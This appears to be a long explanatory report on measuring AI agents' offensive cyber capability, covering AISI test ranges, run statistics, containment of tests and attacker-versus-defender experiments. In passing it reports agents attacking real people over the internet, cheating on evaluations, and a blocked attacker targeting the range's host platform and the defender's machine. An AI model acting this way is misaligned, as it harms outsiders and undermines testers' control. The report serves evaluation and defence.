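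Testers can see where an agent gets stuck by starting some attempts from outside the network and others from inside. If 20% of attempts from outside gain a foothold and 90% of attempts from inside reach the goal, about 18% of full attacks should succeed. The true figure may be lower, because an agent that has just broken in may have raised alerts and used up some of its budget, while an agent placed inside starts fresh. Measuring the true figure requires running the whole attack from outside.

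### What to record besides success

Two agents can have the same success rate although one worked quietly and the other set off every alarm. A test with a live defender should record at least these outcomes as well:

| Outcome | How to record it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Hours from the attacker's first action until the defender concludes that someone has broken in | Some runs end before any detection |
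| Alerts raised | Alerts per run, compared with runs that have no attacker | An alert that nobody reads is not a detection |
| Machines lost | Machines that the attacker controlled and the defender took back | An attacker that captures nothing has nothing to lose |
| Recovery after eviction | Share of evicted attackers that get back in, and how long they take | Weak attackers may never get far enough for an eviction |
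| Cost | Money, tokens and hours for the attacker; staff time and lost service for the defender | Failed runs also cost money |

Estimates of how quickly a defender detects attacks should include the runs that end without detection. Suppose a defender detects one attacker after one hour and another after three, while two others finish undetected after four and six hours. Averaging only the detected runs gives two hours, which makes the defender look fast. Dividing the two detections by all 14 hours of attacking gives one detection per seven hours, which is a better estimate if the chance of detection stays roughly constant.

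Cost is usually best reported per success. If each run costs $100 and a quarter of runs succeed, a success costs $400 on average.

Evaluators also want to know how far failed attempts got. Ghanem said that AISI breaks the task into checkpoints and has an automatic grader read the agent's log and summarise where it got stuck. AISI's experts also sit with a model and give it hints to see how close it is to a solution. Checkpoints work well when the designers know the route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with no deliberately planted route, where the agents still found paths. On a range like that, the tester would do better to count what the agent controls at each moment than to check off expected steps.

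Small chances of detection add up over a long attack. If every step carries a 5% chance of detection and the steps are independent, an attacker gets through 32 steps undetected with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. Halving the chance per step to 2.5% raises that to 44%. An agent that looks stealthy in a test of one short task may therefore have little chance of staying hidden through a whole intrusion.

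The independence assumption matters a lot. Suppose half of all defenders have a 10% chance of detecting each step and the other half detect nothing. The average detection rate is still 5% per step, but an attacker facing a randomly chosen defender goes undetected through all 32 steps about 52% of the time. Suspicion can also build up, so that a defender who ignored the first odd login investigates the third. Multiplying the results of short tests doesn't capture either effect, so the tester has to run the whole attack.

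### How many runs are enough?

Long attacks are expensive to run, so evaluators often have only ten or twenty runs, and a success rate from so few is imprecise. Evaluators usually express this imprecision with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common method includes a true rate only if it would produce a result as high as the observed one or higher at least 2.5% of the time, and a result as low or lower at least 2.5% of the time.

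| Result | True rates that fit |
|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 runs | 7% to 65% |
| 30 successes in 100 runs | 21% to 40% |
| 12 successes in 12 runs | 74% to 100% |
| 0 successes in 12 runs | 0% to 26% |

A model that fails all 12 test attempts might still have a true success rate of one in five, which would be a serious risk if attackers can try repeatedly.

Publishing such intervals is established practice. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of one model, includes them in its chart of how often models built a working attack from a known flaw.

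Testers should also set the rules for discarding runs before the test. According to Mathur, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, excluding one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure problem cut short. A result of 11 out of 11 is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 72%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower that to about 62%. Excluding it seems right because the fault had nothing to do with the attack, but a tester who decides such cases after seeing the results could easily favour one outcome.

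Comparing two conditions takes many runs. If a defender cuts an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%, a tester needs about 200 unpaired runs in each condition for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time on Zero Energy, those 400 runs would cost roughly $67,000 and take about 6,000 hours. Small tests can detect only large effects, so failing to find a significant difference in a small test is not evidence that the defender is useless.

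A worst-case score is also usually too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy results. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% against each of five defenders, and the tester does ten runs against each. The lowest of the five results will be about 32% on average. The tester can correct this by using these runs only to pick the toughest defender, then scoring the agent on a fresh set of runs against it.

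Extra runs against one defender give little information about the others. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), test results support statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but it is unclear how far an ability seen in one context carries over to another. Suppose success rates vary between defenders around an average of 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An estimate of that average from 200 runs against one randomly chosen defender will typically be off by about 30 points, almost entirely because of the choice of defender. Spreading the same 200 runs over 20 randomly chosen defenders cuts the typical error to about 7 points.

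This calculation assumes that the 20 defenders are a random sample of the ones that matter. A tester who uses whichever defenders are available can't assume this, however many runs they do. Even a random sample isn't enough for the worst-case score, since the next defender could be stronger than all 20.

The runs also have to be independent. In the incident AISI disclosed in August 2026, agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online. Successes that rely on the same leftover resource are weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes.

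### A planning model as a yardstick

An agent may fail because the task was nearly impossible or because it chose badly, and a success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Comparing the agent with a reference attacker can help. AISI has used people as a reference, and Ghanem said it was having them try its custom puzzles to see how far they got. Another reference could be the best policy available to an attacker with the same information as the agent, found using a planning model. The three uses that follow are proposals.

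The tester would need a small simulated network whose rules are known exactly, so that a solver can compute the best policy, and a way to present that network to the language model as text. The gap between the best policy and the agent is then a sum over the agent's decisions:

V\*(b₀) − V^π(b₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( V\*(bₜ) − Q\*(bₜ, aₜ) ) | π ]

As before, V\* is the value of the best policy and V^π is the value of the agent's own. Q\*(b, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible. Each term is the value lost by one choice, so the tester can see where an agent went wrong and how much it lost. In the earlier example, where the target is worth 9,000 and one failed attack leads to eviction, attacking without a scan loses 4,490 in a single decision, which would matter on a defended network. Scanning twice is also a mistake, but it loses only 10, too little to matter there.

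The reference policy must not have more information than the agent. If the agent isn't told which type of defender it faces, the type belongs in the hidden state, so that the reference policy has to infer it too. Otherwise the gap between their scores penalizes the agent for lacking information it was never given. An agent that outscores the reference policy has probably found something the modeller left out of the model.

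The tester can also use the model to check the agent's beliefs. At certain points, the tester asks the agent how likely it is that the defender has noticed it. The question might make the agent more careful, so the tester should ask it only in a copy of the run and let the original continue.

A standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.3 probability that the defender has noticed the attack, but the agent reports 0.05. If the defender hasn't noticed, the agent scores 0.0025 and the correct answer of 0.3 scores 0.09, so the overconfident agent looks better. Over many such cases, the agent averages 0.27 and the correct answer averages 0.21. With a planning model, the tester can compare 0.05 with 0.3 directly, without waiting for many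 cases.

However, an agent's stated beliefs may not drive its actions. If it says a machine is almost certainly safe from a particular attack and then tries that attack four times, the statement isn't much use for predicting its behaviour.

The test can also measure how the agent changes its plan after a surprise. Partway through a run, the tester cancels a password the agent has been using and counts the steps until the agent stops relying on it. A copy of the run in which the password still works serves as the control. The tester also varies whether the password fails alone or alongside signs that a defender is responding. An agent that reacts the same way in both cases is ignoring evidence. The reference policy is needed here too, because trying an unreliable attack a second time can be better than quickly changing plans.

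Exact solutions exist only for very small networks, and an agent that plans well in a text version of one could still lack the technical skill for a real attack. These measures would therefore be more useful for explaining an agent's failures than for predicting its success.

### Agents that keep a structured record

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. After dozens of commands in a long attack, an important early discovery may have dropped out of that text or become lost among later results. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Intentest that stores its record in a graph outside the model.

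Each node in the graph is a verified fact about the target. Each edge is an "intent", a line of exploration that must start from one or more facts already in the graph. Copies of the agent working in parallel share the graph, so each can see what the others are trying. A separate module compares the graph with patterns from past attacks and suggests what to do next.

Wang and colleagues compared Intentest with five other agents on web puzzles from real hacking competitions. All six used the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had at most 40 rounds per puzzle. In each round, an agent chose an action, took it and recorded the result. Intentest solved 30 of the 34 puzzles (88.2%), and the best rival, VulnBot, solved 15 (44.1%). On the 12 hard puzzles, Intentest solved nine and VulnBot solved three. Nine out of 12 is consistent with a true success rate from about 43% to 95%, so the size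 of Intentest's advantage on hard puzzles is uncertain, but the overall difference is too large to be explained by chance.

Elicitation can affect a comparison. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, solved none of the hard puzzles, but it stopped after 20.5 rounds on average, about half its budget. The researchers had told it that it could give up after a thorough effort and that some puzzles might have no answer. Different instructions might have raised its score.

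Intentest solved the same puzzles with its suggestions switched off, but more slowly. On hard puzzles, the average successful run took 9.4 rounds with suggestions and 18.3 without. In one puzzle with an automatic filter in front of the website, the version without suggestions spent many rounds on an approach that the filter kept blocking. Wang and colleagues conclude that the graph determines what the agent can solve and the suggestions determine its speed. Switching off the suggestions tested their effect directly, but the conclusion about the graph relies on the comparison with VulnBot, which also differs from Intentest in other ways.

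On a defended network, faster attacks could succeed more often because the defender has fewer rounds in which to detect them. If each round had a 5% chance of detection, an attack lasting 9.4 rounds would go undetected about 62% of the time, and one lasting 18.3 rounds about 39%. The module that made no difference to the success rate in these puzzles might therefore make a large difference on a defended network.

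The graph might need changes for such a network. Wang and colleagues describe its stored facts as immutable, so it would go out of date as the network changed, just as Simon and colleagues' notebook would. It should also record when the agent last checked each fact and how likely that fact is to still be true, much as the attackers with a decay factor did. Wang and colleagues also describe CheckMate, an earlier system in which a classical planner stores the facts and limits the language model's actions. It beat ordinary agents and cost less to run, but such planners need someone to write a list of facts and actions beforehand.

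### What containment takes away

Better design can make a test more realistic only up to a point, because the agent might harm people outside the test. AISI used to give agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. After agents used that access against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made three changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

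The first change is that AISI now expects testers to justify internet access. It had also committed to fine-grained network controls that would keep as much realism as possible. Zero Energy ran with the internet off. An agent without internet access can't download a tool or look up a newly published flaw, so its score may be lower than a real attacker's would be. As a compromise, testers could put copies of public tools and manuals inside the range, then run the same agent with and without them to estimate how much the restriction lowers its score.

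AISI also introduced live monitoring of each evaluation, which can flag or block actions outside the agreed scope. Because the monitor resembles a defender, an agent that runs into it may conclude that the simulated company has noticed the attack. The tester therefore has to keep the monitor's alerts and blocks separate from those of the range's defender.

Stopped runs complicate the score as well. Suppose the monitor stops two of 12 runs and the agent succeeds in eight of the other ten. The success rate is 80% if the tester leaves out the stopped runs, 67% if they count as failures and 83% if they count as successes. Leaving them out could be misleading, because an agent that tries to leave the test environment may be unusually persistent or may have run out of other approaches. Reporting the success rate as 67% to 83% avoids guessing how the stopped runs would have ended.

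In designing tests, AISI decided to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, to limit in advance what it could do, and to check that each task can be solved by the intended route. That check is difficult for the most realistic ranges, because a hardened network with no planted weakness has no intended route, and nobody may know whether a solution exists until an agent finds one. AISI also sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, so the ranges that best resemble a well-defended company may need the tightest containment.

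The official Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, also recommends limited permissions, short-lived passwords and a tested emergency shutdown, and it warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Testers who follow it still need to make sure the agent doesn't mistake an expired password for a defender's response.

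## What do tests without a live defender show?

Three AISI ranges give the clearest evidence of how far an AI agent gets when no defender responds. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defensive tools, while Zero Energy is hardened.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, along a route the designers planted. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours.

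AISI allowed some models up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the cap on its suite of shorter tasks. It ran Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with this full budget. Four slightly older models had only five runs at that level and ten or 15 runs at 10 million tokens. The two oldest, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, never had more than 10 million. Differences between the oldest and newest models' best results therefore partly reflect their budgets, unless the comparison is limited to the first 10 million tokens.

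Models kept making progress as their token budgets grew. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so it would probably have scored higher with a larger budget. AISI later found that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's runs varied widely. The seven that didn't finish must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

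AISI's chart shows this spread as a band from the lowest to the highest number of steps in any run. Such a band tends to widen as runs are added, because each new run could produce an unusually good or bad result. A model with five runs can therefore look more consistent than an equally erratic model with ten.

### Cooling Tower and the May results

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a set of computers that runs physical equipment. It has fewer steps than The Last Ones, but steps have no standard size, so it isn't necessarily easier.

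Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial controls.

A month later, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's statement that this was the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower.

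| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| By 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mid-May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mid-May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

The table has two counts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which summarizes the institute's first post on the model, reports two successes in ten. Help Net Security's article on the May results reports three. The counts are about two weeks apart, so both can be right. The newer checkpoint explains the change in Claude Mythos Preview's count, but neither article explains GPT-5.5's extra success. AISI may have repeated the test or changed the set-up.

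The difference between the two counts hardly matters for judging GPT-5.5. If its true success rate were 25%, two separate batches of ten runs would give different counts about four times in five. But adding the counts to get five in 20 would be a mistake, because the May figure may include some of the earlier runs.

Claude Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two batches of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. The new successes on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. The April results also don't establish which of the two companies' models was better. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put them at a similar level.

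Even a real jump in the success rate can come from a small gain in reliability. Suppose all 32 steps of The Last Ones are independent and equally hard. A model that completes each step 96.3% of the time finishes three attacks in ten, and at 98.4% it finishes six. At 90%, it finishes only about 3% of attacks, so it would usually score zero in ten runs. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a model that scores zero on a long range may still be close to succeeding, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish the number of completed steps as well.

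AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has only some of these defences.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The fictional company's network has three separately administered parts, for corporate systems, network management, and research. According to Help Net Security, its defences include single sign-on (one central login for many services), a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection.

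The agent started on a machine connected to the network, with no passwords for the company's systems. Its objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems by recovering the stored, scrambled form of their main administrator's password. AISI gave it no other guidance.

Zero Energy had no planted route, so an agent could have failed because the network had no way in. An agent that succeeded had found a weakness nobody had put there for it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the NCSC's review had not found a complete route to the objective. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but on 1 December it reported that two had.

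| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's short network tasks but solved nothing here. A long attack can magnify a small difference in reliability, as in the 32-step example, but GPT-5.6 Sol may also have lacked one skill that the range requires. Both Astra models had perfect scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less.

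GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, so about half of its runs took longer than that. Some headlines used its fastest run instead. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

An attacker making one attempt should plan for the median. Someone who launches 12 copies at once might see the first success after about five hours, but would have to pay for all 12 until then, which comes to roughly $600 to $700 rather than $50 at the rates these runs imply. Twelve simultaneous intruders would also be easier for a defender to notice.

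According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses during the attack, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour, perhaps because agents could finish easier ranges without it. If so, a test on a weakly defended range can miss an ability that the range doesn't require.

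The results show that the models can learn by experimenting on a hardened network, but not whether they can do so without being detected. A live defender would make such experimenting riskier, because each failed attempt could alert the defender to the agent.

### Conditions that made success easier

The test differed from an attack on a well-defended company in several ways, and most of them helped the models.

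The lack of a security team was probably the biggest help to the models. If a team had a hypothetical 5% chance each hour of finding and evicting the attacker, an attack of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length would escape eviction about 45% of the time, and one of GPT-6 Astra's median length about 11%. Two models with the same perfect score would then perform very differently. The models might also work differently if they knew someone was watching. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said such attacks would be detectable but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

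Automatic endpoint protection made Zero Energy harder than The Last Ones, but it is only part of many companies' defenses. When the software blocks an action in the range, the agent can try something else. In a company with a security team, someone could investigate the block. The test therefore measured whether the agents could get past the software, but not what people might do with its warnings.

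Some Windows protections were off, which may also have raised the result. AISI had disabled virtualization-based security, which isolates sensitive parts of Windows from the rest of the system, because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines. One of its features, Credential Guard, protects stored login secrets. The objective was a login secret, so the lack of Credential Guard could matter, but not for an attack route that avoided the machines and secrets it would have protected.

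The range also had only security updates from before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This made the attack easier than it would be against a company that installs every update immediately, but perhaps no easier than against one that is months behind. The agent could not look up the missing updates online, so they helped it only if it already knew about them or found the flaws itself.

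The faulty router gave both Astra models an advantage that AISI had not intended. It made Zero Energy roughly like a test that starts inside the network, which testers often run on purpose, assuming that someone has already broken in. The models still had to find a way to administrative control, but their results provide little evidence about whether they could have broken in through the company's outward-facing machines.

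Such mistakes are hard to classify when a network has no planted route. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations, and an agent that exploits a flaw in the test equipment has not necessarily beaten the simulated company's defences. But real companies also misconfigure routers, and the designers' review missed this error, so finding it is some evidence of the skill the range was built to measure. Only a rerun with the router fixed can show whether the agent could succeed without that flaw.

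The objective was also narrow. A run ended once the agent had recovered the administrator's secret. A thief would still have to find the valuable research, copy it and get it out. Administrative control makes those tasks much easier, but each one takes time and gives defenders another chance to detect the intrusion.

AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off. Public versions of the Astra models have protections against misuse, so an ordinary customer would probably do worse than AISI did. Turning safeguards off doesn't distort a measurement of what the models can do, but it matters for estimating who could use that ability. In comments that Mathur quotes, AISI lists safeguards and monitoring among the barriers between a controlled test and a real attack, along with gaining initial access and avoiding or outpacing a security team. Safeguards may matter less if, as Haigh expects,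 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have similar abilities during 2027.

### Conditions that held the models back

The lack of internet access worked against the models, and AISI said that better elicitation, such as improved software around the model or a larger budget, could improve the results.

These limits could hardly have lowered the success rate, because both Astra models solved every completed run, though better elicitation could have made the attacks faster or cheaper. But a security team, newer updates or a fixed router could have made some of the attacks fail. Removing all the artificial conditions could therefore lower the Astra models' success count on this network, but not raise it.

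GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, so internet access or better tools could have raised its score, but a security team could not have lowered it. Either better elicitation or a defender might therefore narrow the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models.

The simulated network could have been easier or harder to attack than a real one. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI calls unusual today because most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and security. The models therefore had fewer machines to search and no cloud security to deal with. But they also had no forgotten old systems to exploit, and no staff to trick or to leave passwords exposed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh observed that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

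### A floor and a warning

AISI calls its findings a floor on what the models can do, even though GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could hardly have scored higher on Zero Energy. This makes sense if AISI means that the models may also be capable of harder tasks, which Zero Energy can't measure. In the blog post that Engadget quotes, AISI said that the models' novel behaviour suggests that "their capabilities likely exceed what we have shared."

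The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) discusses the same test. Besides his point about capable security teams, Haigh cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But Help Net Security reports that he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks without human help.

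AISI and the NCSC can both be right. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra could break into 60 of 100 hardened companies if nobody responded, but only 15 with their security teams on duty. AISI would be right that the model can defeat hardened networks without help, and that one simulated network doesn't mark the limit of its ability. The NCSC would be right that most of these companies would withstand an attack, and also right to worry, because 15 breaches in 100 is a lot when an attempt costs a few hundred dollars.

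These numbers are invented, and the evidence from Zero Energy would also be consistent with 2 breaches or with 95. GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, which supports Haigh's caution about hardened organisations. His point about security teams remains open, because none of AISI's three ranges had a security team for the models to evade.

Missing evidence of this kind is easy to misreport as a finding. In April, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably" carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. AISI had said only that it could not be sure whether the model could, because it had not tested the model on well-defended systems. Reading Zero Energy as proof that AI can now beat a security team would also go beyond the evidence, this time by overstating what AI can do.

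## What happens when a live defender is added?

A live defender can reduce an AI attacker's success to zero, but in the tests so far this has happened mainly because the defender changed the network before the attacker had achieved much. In the most detailed tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. Claude Opus 4.6 controlled the attacker in every defended run. It averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, so it was a capable attacker but well behind the two models that later solved Zero Energy.

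The attacker knew only where to enter the network and had to discover the rest. The defender had a map of the network, administrator passwords and, on the larger ranges, access to the monitoring tools. It checked the logs at intervals and could block addresses, stop programs, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoys. A language model chose among these responses, so the same defender could behave differently from one run to the next.

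### Three ways to place a defender

The first defended tests used MHBench, an open platform of simulated networks with two to 30 machines, which came out of research on deceiving attackers. Each target machine holds a flag, and each run lasts 60 minutes. With no defender, the attacker captured 67 of 164 flags across eight networks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then added defenders to two of these networks, in three arrangements:

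- At a chokepoint, one defender protects a single machine on an important route through the network.
- With one defender per machine, each agent protects its own machine and doesn't coordinate with the others.
- A central defender has full control of every machine.

They tried each arrangement with two defender models, Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

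| Flags captured | Six machines | 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| Chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender per machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Central defender | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending the chokepoint did little because the attacker could go around it. On the small network, a second web server had the same flaw as the protected one. On the large network, ten web servers had this flaw. The researchers tried three positions for the defender there. One was a database that the attacker never reached, even when there was no defender.

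The paper still reports a 33% success rate for that database defender because it counts every flag the attacker failed to capture, even though the attacker missed just as many with no defender. In another position, the defender scored 30% even though the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than it did with no defender.

The paper's summary claims also overstate its results. The paper describes a fall from 100% to 0% on both networks, but the larger network started at 67%. The 0 to 55% range it gives for attackers' success against defenders leaves out the chokepoint runs, where attackers captured 60 to 70% of the flags.

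On the larger network, the defenders kept the attacker from capturing any flags by setting every machine to refuse network connections by default, which made all the servers unreachable. Their instructions had told them to keep services running, but the score didn't check whether they had. Hammar and Stadler's rule that responded to every alert had the same weakness. A company that made its servers unreachable would be safe from the attacker but unable to serve its customers, so the fall from 20 flags to none is weak evidence of how well an AI agent can defend a working network.

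On the larger network, a well-placed central defender using Opus 4.6 cost $1.31 for the session, compared with $63 for 30 separate defenders.

### Results on two professional ranges

The same researchers also used two exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government training. One simulates a technology company with about 20 machines. The other, a military exercise, simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. These exercises have no flags, so the score is the number of machines the attacker fully controls. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

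| Range | Defender | Duration | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None, several sessions | About 48 h in total | 16, some outside the original 15 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
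| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the enterprise range, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the Opus 4.6 defender made the attacker three times slower and cut the number of machines lost by 45%. Both figures use the second of two undefended sessions as the baseline, the one in which the attacker did better. In the first, the attacker took six machines, the same number as in the defended session, though some workstations had crashed, which limited what it could take.

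The threefold delay is uncertain too. In sessions longer than eight hours, the attacker's software began summarising its earlier work to save space, which lost passwords and made it repeat scans. The 12-hour run was long enough for this, so some of the delay may have come from the lost information. The attacker also copied the passwords of the whole domain (the part of the network that shares one set of accounts) after about four and a half hours. Without a defender, it finished everything in 4 hours and 11 minutes, so the delay before this decisive step may have been much less than threefold.

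The defender lost because it changed the passwords of all the company's accounts but left the default passwords on the monitoring system, an oversight that a human team could also make. The attacker logged in to that system and found records of the defender's commands, which included a new administrator password.

On the military range, the attacker took 16 machines in about 48 hours without a defender, and none in less than seven hours with one. Besides the difference in time, the undefended sessions seem to have built on one another. The first undefended session, in which the attacker took three machines in just over four hours, is a fairer comparison.

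### Hardening before contact or reacting during the attack

None of these runs measured the effect of hardening alone. To do that, the researchers could have let the defender prepare the network, then removed the defender before starting the attacker. The timings give some idea of what the result would have been.

On MHBench, defenders finished their initial hardening within 15 minutes. Without a defender, the attacker needed 22 or 29 minutes to capture its first flag. The well-placed defenders had therefore closed the network before the attacker would normally have captured anything, so hardening probably explains most of the fall on MHBench.

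Hardening also explains most of the delay on the enterprise range. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the new passwords, which the attacker had to find. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after about two hours and blocked its address but never contained it.

The clearest example of a defender reacting to an attacker comes from the military range. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker 32 minutes after its first scan and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in and failed. But it was working from a single machine, so it was easier to block than an intruder with many.

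The alias2-mini run on the same range casts doubt on how much that reaction mattered. This defender put its blocking rules on its own computer instead of on the firewalls, watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached, and didn't detect the attack. The attacker still took no machines, which the researchers attribute to the range's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts, so an almost useless defender got the same score as a good one. The undefended attacker had taken three machines in about the same time, but the difference between three and zero could be variation between runs.

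On the enterprise range, the smaller model noticed suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, and removed the remains of an older intrusion that Opus 4.6 had missed. The paper calls this detection ten times faster, but by these figures it was six times faster. The smaller model changed no account passwords and left the monitoring system's default passwords in place. In the fourth hour, one of its agents tightened the login settings on its own computer and locked out the whole defence. The attacker took 11 machines, as many as it had without a defender, because the smaller model did not make effective use of its early detection.

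The attacker made detection easy. It was instructed to work slowly and quietly, but it scanned widely and guessed passwords so often that it set off thousands of alerts. The researchers acknowledge that their results probably overestimate how well such defenders would detect a real intruder.

### Single runs and commercial interests

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report one result for each combination of network, placement and defender model. The 30 flags on the larger network aren't 30 independent trials, because the machines share flaws and one defensive decision can protect them all. By the earlier confidence interval method, one failed attack is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0 to 97.5%.

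Still, luck is an unlikely explanation for the MHBench zeros taken together. The attacker captured nothing in any of the eight runs with a central defender or one defender per machine, across two networks and two defender models. The professional ranges have no comparable repetition, and the researchers say that the variation between runs needs statistical evaluation.

Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents, and others work for CYBER RANGES. The paper declares no competing interests, although a finding that small, private models can defend networks would help Alias Robotics sell its product, and a finding that ranges need AI defenders would help CYBER RANGES sell its own. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the paper describes alias2-mini's failure in detail. But it is a good reason to rely more on the tables than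 on the summary, and to want a replication by researchers with no commercial stake in the results.

A live defender also gave the attacker something new to exploit outside the simulated company. In one run, both agents used the same management computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. In other runs, when the attacker was blocked, it targeted the platform hosting the range and the defender's computer, until the researchers put both off limits in its instructions. Without these changes, an attack might have succeeded because of a leak in the test set-up rather than a weak defence.

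### Does an improving defender keep the test useful?

Fixed tests become too easy as models improve. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders would stay hard without anyone having to rebuild them, because a better model makes both the attacker and the defender stronger.

This assumes that skill in attack and defense rises together, and their own results suggest that it need not. On MHBench, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but defended as well as Opus 4.6. Closing down a simple network seems to require much less skill than breaking into one, at least when nobody checks whether the network still works.

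A test can also become too hard to be useful. Opus 4.6 captured no flags against a well-placed defender, and alias2-mini captured none with no defender present. Opus 4.6 is clearly the better attacker, but a score of zero for both would hide that. A test can't distinguish between attackers if they all score zero, just as it can't if they all score 100%.

Even when scores stay in the middle, an improving defender makes them hard to compare over time. Suppose an evaluator tests an old and a new model in both roles, with these invented results:

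| Attacker's success | Old defender | New defender |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 40% | 10% |
| New attacker | 80% | 40% |

A company that still uses the old defender now faces a new attacker that succeeds twice as often as the old one did. An evaluator who always uses the latest model on both sides might miss this change, because they would report 40% each time.

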